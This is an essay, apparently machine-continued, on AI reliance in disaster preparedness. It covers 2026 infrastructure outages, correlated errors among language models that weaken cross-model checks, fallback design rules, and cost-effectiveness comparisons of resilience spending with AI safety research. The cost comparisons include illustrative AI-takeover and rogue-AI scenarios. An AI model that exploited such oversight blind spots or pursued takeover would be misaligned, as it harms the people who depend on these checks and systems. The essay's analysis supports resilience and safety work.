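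The flood reached 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. According to Scribner's *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (2026), switching to a backup radio seldom takes more than 60 seconds in an ordinary failure. That protects well against one broken transmitter, but not against trouble at most of the country's centres. The FAA stopped departures for more than four hours, and about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. The Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026) reports that airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights between Friday and Sunday.

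L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. L3Harris may be describing the same event, but its account puts less blame on the installation. Bedford's account is still preliminary, according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). The FAA has halted installation of the new routers, according to Richardson's *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* (2026). On about 60 similar routers, it has also switched off the function that caused the flood.

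Workday's incident was smaller but is the most awkward for anyone who designs backups, because it could not have happened without the backup. The company keeps a disaster recovery site so that customers can still pay their staff if the main site fails. Services at the recovery site unexpectedly wrote to the live databases and left inconsistent records.

### Whether AI was to blame

In *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (2026), published by eNCA, the French news agency AFP attributed the outages mainly to old, complicated systems and to a rush to protect them from threats created by AI. AI tools had found an unusual number of security flaws that autumn, and organisations were hurrying to fix them. AFP also mentioned dependence on a few cloud companies and cuts to the staff who maintain older systems.

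The evidence for this explanation is uneven and is strongest for the National Security Agency. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked that outage to fixes for flaws in PHP, a language behind many websites. Some systems did not come back up after the fixes. Hochstein found no such explicit link for the other eight. Bank executives reportedly told Congress that security fixes caused the outages, according to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026), and experts quoted in Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) thought this likely. JPMorgan Chase's statement mentioned only a bug.

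Old infrastructure explains the FAA's failure fairly well, since the new router overwhelmed older equipment. It does not explain Microsoft's, because the defect came from a recent update and was worst on the newest servers. Microsoft also said that AI and AI agents had not caused its outage. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science, complained in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) that nobody had fully explained anything. His complaint is too harsh on Microsoft but fair to most of the others.

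US officials say the outages were unconnected, and nothing published contradicts them. But unconnected systems can still become unreliable at the same time if everyone is rushing to install fixes. Suppose three backups share no equipment. In four weeks out of five, each has a 5% chance of failing. In the fifth, when staff are hurriedly changing software, each has a 30% chance. The average is 10%, and if the risk were 10% every week, the chance of all three failing together would be 0.1%. With the uneven risk, it is 0.55% (0.8 × 0.05³ + 0.2 × 0.3³), more than five times as high.

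No one went hungry because of the November outages, and power and water kept running. The outages still led to panic buying, according to *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026). A food plan would have to cope with panic buying while its own software was failing.

### Where preparedness already uses AI

Weather forecasting has gone furthest in adopting AI. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which supplies forecasts to national weather services, put an AI model into daily operation in February 2025. It runs alongside the older model, which calculates the weather from the laws of physics, so forecasters have an alternative to AI. But both models start from the same observations, and the AI model was trained on reconstructions of past weather that researchers made using the physics model.

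AI forecasts would also be least trustworthy in the disasters that matter most here. In a 2025 paper, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed all category 3 to 5 hurricanes from an AI weather model's training data. The model then failed to forecast category 5 storms and predicted weaker ones instead. A nuclear winter would be much further from anything in the records than a strong hurricane. Systems that forecast weather, harvests or supermarket sales could all go wrong at once if they were trained on ordinary years, even if each came from a different company.

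The UN World Food Programme's HungerMap LIVE already uses machine learning to estimate hunger in places without recent surveys, but groups of human analysts still make the official famine classifications. Preparedness systems can also share a dependency on a single source of money. In the best-known recent failure in famine warning, the American network FEWS NET went offline for months in 2025 after the US government froze foreign aid.

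Grid operators routinely use machine learning to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms. Britain's system operator uses AI forecasts of solar power in its control room. Language models had a much smaller role in the plans operators had published by 2025. That year, California's grid operator announced a trial of a system to read reports about equipment outages, which its engineers had been searching by keyword. A bad summary could mislead an engineer, but that is very different from letting a model open circuit breakers.

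Large food retailers use automated forecasts to decide what to order, and many buy the software from the same few companies. When criminals attacked one of these companies, Blue Yonder, in November 2024, the British supermarket chain Morrisons had to use a backup process for its fresh food warehouses, and Starbucks managers in the United States recorded working hours by hand. Both chains stayed open because people could still do the work another way.

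Emergency messages can also depend on an AI supplier. The US National Weather Service stopped using AI to translate warnings into Spanish, Chinese and other languages for most of April 2025 because its contract with the supplier had lapsed. The forecasts and transmitters still worked, but people who did not read English lost the translated warnings.

The suppliers of AI models can also fail or be told to stop. Anthropic's models were returning errors on the day of the ground stop. The shutdown of two of the company's models in June 2026 would have stopped any backup that relied on them, however many data centres the backup used.

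### Different models, same mistakes

A wrong answer from an AI system can be harder to spot than an outage, especially if a second system checks it and gives the same answer. For example, officials might use two models to assess whether a region has enough grain and treat matching answers as confirmation.

Software engineers encountered an earlier version of this problem in the 1980s. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately from the same specification, then ran each on a million test cases. Individually, the programs were very reliable. But in 1,255 of the cases, two or more programs failed together, far more often than independent mistakes would produce, because different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the task.

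Language models may be less independent than those programmers, since companies train them on much of the same text and by similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, and larger and more accurate models also tended to share errors, even when different companies had built them. Goel and colleagues found a similar trend the same year in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

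Correlated errors could greatly weaken a check that compares two models' answers, because the check misses an error when both models give the same wrong answer. Suppose each model is wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of questions and give the same wrong answer on about 1.3%. If instead both are wrong on 12% of questions and agree on 60% of those, they give the same wrong answer on 7.2%.

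These tests may exaggerate the problem. Some exam questions have mistakes in the official answer key, so two models that agree on an answer marked wrong may both be right. Multiple choice questions are also unlike running a grid, and the models in the studies are now old. Still, better models shared more errors, which suggests that progress alone won't make their errors independent. A person measuring the grain in the silo is a much better check than a third model.

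### The case for using AI anyway

Refusing to use AI would also lead to deaths. Google's AI flood forecasts cover more than 100 countries, including many rivers with no gauges. Nearing and colleagues found in 2024 that AI could predict extreme floods on ungauged rivers five days ahead about as reliably as the main existing system could on the day. Towns that had no warning system before have little reason to worry that the new one could fail at the same time as other systems that rely on AI.

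AI could also shorten repairs. In Microsoft's outage, engineers took about three hours after the first serious alert to work out that the overload came from missing servers, not extra traffic. An AI system that could read the logs of thousands of servers might do this in minutes. AI could also help defenders fix flaws before attackers use them, although Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, told ABC News that people have become much better at finding flaws but have not sped up as much at fixing them.

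The beta-factor model shows how both sides of this argument can be right. Suppose three older backups each have a 10% chance of failing, and 5% of that risk comes from causes that would disable all three at once. AI then halves each backup's chance of failing to 5%, but because all three now use the same AI model, half of the remaining risk is shared. Someone relying on a single backup is half as likely to lose it, but the chance of losing all three rises from about 0.6% to 2.5%.

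Most emergencies are small, and one working backup is enough. For these, AI is a clear improvement. In a nuclear winter or a worldwide power failure, however, losing every backup at once could kill millions of people, and nobody outside could help. It therefore makes sense to use AI for everyday work and for the first line of backup, as long as at least one fallback works without it.

### Design rules and their costs

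In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and several partner agencies published principles for using AI in systems that control physical equipment. They advised that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these systems. They also told operators to keep people responsible for decisions, plan for the AI to fail, and make sure staff keep the skills to work without it.

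| Rule | What it protects against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one fallback that people can run by hand | Failure of the AI model, cloud or network | Wages, training and slower work |
| Use different models, clouds and update channels | One supplier failing or being shut down | A second contract, and staff who know both systems |
| Send updates to a few machines first | Faults that appear quickly | More days exposed to known security flaws |
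| Test backups at peak load with some equipment missing | Hidden defects like Microsoft's | Spare equipment and some risk to normal service |
| Stop recovery sites from changing live records | Incidents like Workday's | A slower switch to the backup |
| Hold drills with AI switched off | Lost skills and forgotten dependencies | Lost working time, and more mistakes on the day |

Manual fallback should usually come first because it protects against the widest range of faults. If a utility has 100 operators and each practices two days a year at $400 a day, the practice would cost $80,000 a year. The utility would also need enough staff to keep working manually for longer than a drill, which could cost far more if it has already cut jobs.

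Buying from different suppliers costs more than it appears to, and often helps less. A second system could roughly double licence and setup costs, and both suppliers might use the same underlying model. Before paying, buyers should ask each supplier which model, cloud, login service and update channel it uses, and require notice of any change. Running a model on a local computer avoids the cloud, but towns that run the same model share its defects.

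If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty file to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But Microsoft did introduce its July update gradually, and the defect stayed hidden until November. Only a test with the right hardware and a heavy enough load would have found it. Delaying an update is also risky when attackers already know about the flaw it fixes. A utility could install an urgent fix on its main system immediately and leave the backup unchanged for a week, provided the backup is disconnected from the internet.

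A drill needs to remove the AI and everything it depends on. If staff close the chatbot but keep their email, online maps and cloud login, they will not discover that the list of grain silos is in a shared folder they could not open in a real outage. Organisers could begin with one office for two hours and later extend the drill to a full day across power, food and communications. They should hold it in an ordinary week, with the normal systems ready to take over, so that it does not interrupt real deliveries.

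## How cost estimates compare resilience with AI safety

Money for drills, radios and food plans could instead pay for research that makes an AI catastrophe less likely. In 2021, Denkenberger and colleagues compared spending on preparation for infrastructure loss with spending on AI safety research. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022), by the same four researchers, made the same comparison for resilient foods. Most of their results favour resilience, but they depend heavily on a few people's guesses, and AI has changed a great deal since.

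### What the two papers compare

A worldwide plan for infrastructure loss would cost about $30 million, according to the 2021 paper. About $5 million of this would buy a radio network with 10 large two-way stations and 4,000 receivers with printers, putting 80% of the world's population within a day's walk of printed instructions. The rest would pay for writing and testing the instructions and for government planning. Protecting just the US grid against solar storms and electromagnetic pulse would cost around $20 billion.

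Both papers measure benefits as a share of humanity's long-term potential, meaning everything people and their descendants might achieve over thousands or millions of years. Extinction would destroy all of that potential, and a disaster with survivors could destroy some of it, for example if civilisation never fully recovered.

The researchers gave most inputs as a range. A computer picked a value for each one, calculated how much good resilience and AI safety would each do per dollar, and repeated this up to 32,000 times. The "confidence" in the papers is the share of these trials in which resilience did more good per dollar.

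| | Infrastructure loss: Denkenberger and poll | Infrastructure loss: Sandberg | Resilient foods: Denkenberger and survey | Resilient foods: Sandberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of preparing | $30 million | $50 million | $80 million | $40 million |
| Yearly chance of the worst disaster | 0.3% | 0.09% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Long-term potential lost in it | 16% | 7% | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss averted | 40% | 3% | 30% | 20% |
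| Years the plan stays useful | 25 | 20 | 20 | 75 |
| **Chance that the last dollar beats AI safety** | **88%** | **50%** | **84%** | **93%** |
| **Chance that the whole sum beats AI safety** | **95%** | **76%** | **92%** | **97%** |
| **Average good per dollar, relative to AI safety** | **100 times** | **0.2 times** | **20 times** | **10 times** |

*Inputs are averages. The worst disaster is a near-total loss of industry in the 2021 paper and a full-scale war between the US and Russia in the 2022 paper.*

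The 2021 paper's conclusion gives 50% to 88% confidence in spending about $40 million to prepare for infrastructure loss, but these figures apply to the last dollar of that sum. The 2022 paper gives two figures as 86% and 95% in its abstract but as 84% and 93% in its results.

An option can win most trials and still do less good on average. For example, a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of paying $100 is worse than a guaranteed $1 nine times out of ten, but the ticket is worth $10 on average. In Sandberg's version of the infrastructure model, resilience wins 76% of the trials, yet AI safety does five times as much good per dollar on average because it does enormous good in a few trials. A donor who wants to do the most good on average should prefer AI safety in that version and resilience in the other three.

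Both papers report their highest confidence, 98% or more, for the next dollar spent on resilience. Both use a model in which the value of each further dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent. When the 2021 paper came out, less than $100,000 had gone directly into plans for infrastructure loss, so the next dollar was worth about 300 times as much as the 30 millionth. If the total has since reached $1 million, the next dollar is worth a tenth of what it was then.

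### Who supplied the numbers

Sandberg alone supplied one version of each model. For the other, Denkenberger combined his own inputs with other people's opinions. In 2018 he polled the audience after a talk at a San Francisco conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good. About half chose the highest option for the damage from infrastructure loss, a loss of 10% to 100% of humanity's potential, which the researchers recorded as 30%. For the food model, ALLFED surveyed 32 researchers, and eight replied, including two of the paper's authors.

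The estimates differ most on how much of the harm from infrastructure loss a plan could avert. The poll implies 40%, while Sandberg put it at 3%. Nobody has carried out such a plan in a real disaster, so there is little evidence for choosing between the two figures.

The AI inputs come mostly from earlier work by the Oxford Prioritisation Project and two researchers at Oxford. The 2022 paper combines two estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity's potential this century, which average about 5%. It estimates that about 500 people will be working on AI safety when dangerous systems arrive, and assumes that doubling all their work would prevent 3% of the bad outcomes. It compares resilience spending with extra money for AI safety after the field has already spent $3 billion.

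These inputs predate today's systems. The 2021 paper describes AI as generally able to do only one task, such as playing the quiz show Jeopardy!, and the 2022 paper cites GPT-3 as a sign that AI was becoming more general. Updating the inputs could move the result either way. A higher chance of catastrophe would make safety research more valuable, but each extra dollar would do less if the field already had far more people and money.

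### Which AI disasters the models include

The infrastructure model covers several disasters that AI could cause. Denkenberger and colleagues listed a computer virus built with narrow AI, meaning AI that can do only particular tasks, in a draft posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The published paper includes coordinated cyberattacks and a deliberate worldwide power cut to stop a rogue AI system. However, the researchers knew of no numerical estimate for a global cyberattack, and the evidence they cite for their probabilities is mostly about solar storms and nuclear war. The model therefore includes AI as a cause without an estimate of how much risk it adds.

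The food model includes a devastating crop disease among its smaller disasters. Its probability of nuclear war is based on a study of false alarms and the number of years without such a war, and falls with each further peaceful year. Lowering the probability this way would be a mistake if AI is making war more likely.

The 2022 paper also treats AI catastrophe and nuclear war as independent, although each could affect the other. For example, a war could destroy chip factories and delay dangerous AI. Neither paper accounts for the possibility that food stores would make leaders more willing to shut down a dangerous AI system.

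The researchers wrote in their draft that AI safety matters more overall than resilience and should receive more money in total. They argued that some money should still go to resilience because it had received so little before.

### What the evaluators objected to

The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, asked three outside experts to review *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. Alex Bates gave it an overall score of 40 out of 100, Anca Hanea 80 and Scott Janzwood 65.

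Bates, who has worked on cost-effectiveness for ten years, was the most critical. He objected that the paper compares resilient foods with AI safety instead of with doing nothing, so a mediocre food plan could look excellent beside a worse AI plan. He found the survey too small and too close to the authors, and said Sandberg's version was effectively a survey of one person. He also thought it absurd on its face that $86 million could avert around 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war, especially because the model seems to assume that food distribution survives.

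Bates also questioned the high value assigned to the first dollars spent. He argued that money spent on inventing a food achieves nothing until the invention is complete. The authors replied that early research is cheap and raises the chance of success. Their answer is convincing for planning and small experiments but weaker for a pilot factory, which is useless until it is finished.

The authors conceded that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. If preparing cost ten times as much, resilient foods' average advantages would shrink from 20 and 10 times to 2 and 1 times. They also said that Sandberg had not seen the other version's inputs. They said they wanted to attract new money to resilient foods rather than divert money from AI safety.

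Three of the paper's four authors are associated with ALLFED, which could gain funding because of the paper's conclusion. Janzwood, a political scientist who disclosed that Sandberg is a friend, considered this kind of self-advocacy common and the authors' disclosure sufficient. Disclosure warns readers but doesn't remove any bias from the survey. Bates suggested a better remedy when he proposed rerunning the model without the answers from ALLFED's researchers. His conclusion that it would be premature to move money from AI safety based on this paper alone is fair, particularly now that the authors have raised their cost estimates.

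### Estimates from outside ALLFED

In 2022, a researcher at Rethink Priorities spent 15 to 20 hours estimating the value of large trials of resilient foods. The resulting report, *Speedrun*, puts the cost at about $260 million for each 0.01 percentage points cut from existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential), with a range of $2.2 million to $2.7 billion.

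Rethink Priorities' estimate is roughly 100 times less favourable to resilience than ALLFED's own. Much of the gap comes from how likely each thinks a full-scale nuclear war is to lead to an existential catastrophe. Rethink Priorities put the chance at 0.12% to 2%, while ALLFED's survey put it at 1% to 90%. They disagree mainly about whether civilisation would recover from a nuclear winter, and much less about ways of producing food, such as seaweed farming or greenhouses. Dividing the food model's average advantages over AI safety by 100 would make AI safety 5 to 10 times better than resilience.

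JuanGarcia lists several other independent estimates. CEARCH, a charity research group, recommends persuading governments to prepare, which it estimates is about 30 times as cost-effective as a typical charity recommended by GiveWell. It expects a $1 million campaign to prevent 6,000 deaths on average, or one for every $170. CEARCH attributes most of the risk of sudden cooling to volcanoes, so its case depends less on the dispute over soot. Vasco Grilo, another researcher, guessed that the benefit was of the same order of magnitude as that of GiveWell's top charities.

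Nuño Sempere, who evaluated several organisations concerned with the long-term future, disagreed strongly with ALLFED's figures for cost overruns and for how much its work would help if people used it. He still found the case for an organisation in this area relatively solid. JuanGarcia points out that Sempere's evaluation is several years old.

The estimates from CEARCH and Grilo cover people alive today. On that measure, the 2022 paper estimates that AI safety costs $16 to $12,000 per life saved. CEARCH's $170 falls within that range, so these figures cannot show which cause is more cost-effective.

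### How AI changes the comparison

A simpler model makes it easier to see what matters. For either cause,

lives saved = chance of the disaster × deaths × share of deaths the plan averts × chance that people use the plan

Suppose a donor has $50 million. Suppose also that infrastructure loss has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and would kill 2 billion people. A plan would prevent 20% of those deaths if governments used it, but there is only a 10% chance that they would. On average, the plan would save 40,000 lives a year, or 800,000 in total if it stays useful for 20 years.

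For AI safety, suppose there is a 10% chance that AI takes over at the end of those 20 years and kills all 8 billion people. Another $50 million of research would avert 0.1% of that risk if AI developers used it, and there is a 50% chance that they would. On average, this would save 400,000 lives. Together, the 0.1% and the 50% chance give a 0.05% reduction in the risk, which follows from the 2022 paper's figures if $3 billion more would prevent 3% of bad outcomes and every dollar did equal good.

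| Assumption | Lives saved by resilience | Lives saved by AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 800,000 | 400,000 |
| AI doubles the risk of infrastructure loss | 1,600,000 | 400,000 |
| A takeover is 50% likely and comes after 5 years | 500,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Both changes | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

*Average lives saved by $50 million, for illustration.*

As with nuclear war, doubling the risk doubles the value of resilience. An early takeover shortens the time in which resilience could help, but this matters less than the higher probability of takeover. In the third row, the plan has a 50% chance of lasting 20 years and a 50% chance of lasting 5, which averages 12.5 years. Its value falls by three-eighths, or by half if the count leaves out people whom the takeover would kill later. The value of AI safety rises fivefold in the same row because a takeover is five times as likely.

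The 2022 paper notes that a friendly advanced AI could also shorten the useful life of today's plans, because it might provide much better ways of surviving a food crisis.

Other inputs affect the result even more than AI does. In the example, a plan averts 2% of deaths on average (20% × 10%). Using the poll's 40% instead would raise the number of lives resilience saves in the first row from 800,000 to 16 million, while a tenfold rise in costs would cut it to 80,000. The choice of goal can also reverse the ranking. Two billion deaths are a quarter of humanity, but Sandberg thought infrastructure loss would destroy only 7% of humanity's long-term potential. By that measure, resilience in the first row would do as much good as saving 224,000 lives, and AI safety would rank higher.

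### Funding since 2024

JuanGarcia wrote in November 2025 that most funders of work on global catastrophes had shifted the vast majority of their efforts since 2024 to AI safety, AI policy and biological risks from AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had almost stopped funding work on other global catastrophic risks. Some other donors were replacing global health aid that the US government had cut. ALLFED halved its programmes and team in 2025 and put several food projects on hold. It needed about $400,000 more than it expected from major funders to keep its core staff and main projects going for a year.

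The shift towards AI continued with the closure of the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker within the effective altruism movement. Its parent organisation is replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund, which will focus on AI safety and governance. Some government money has gone to resilience instead. Britain's food department more than doubled its food resilience team in May 2026.

Donors who expect an early takeover have good reason to favour AI safety, as the third row of the table shows. But $400,000 is about 0.013% of the $3 billion assumed for AI safety in the two papers, so moving it there would hardly change the field. Losing that money could end much of the research on feeding people after infrastructure loss, including loss caused by the AI-enabled cyberattacks that many of the same funders want to prevent.
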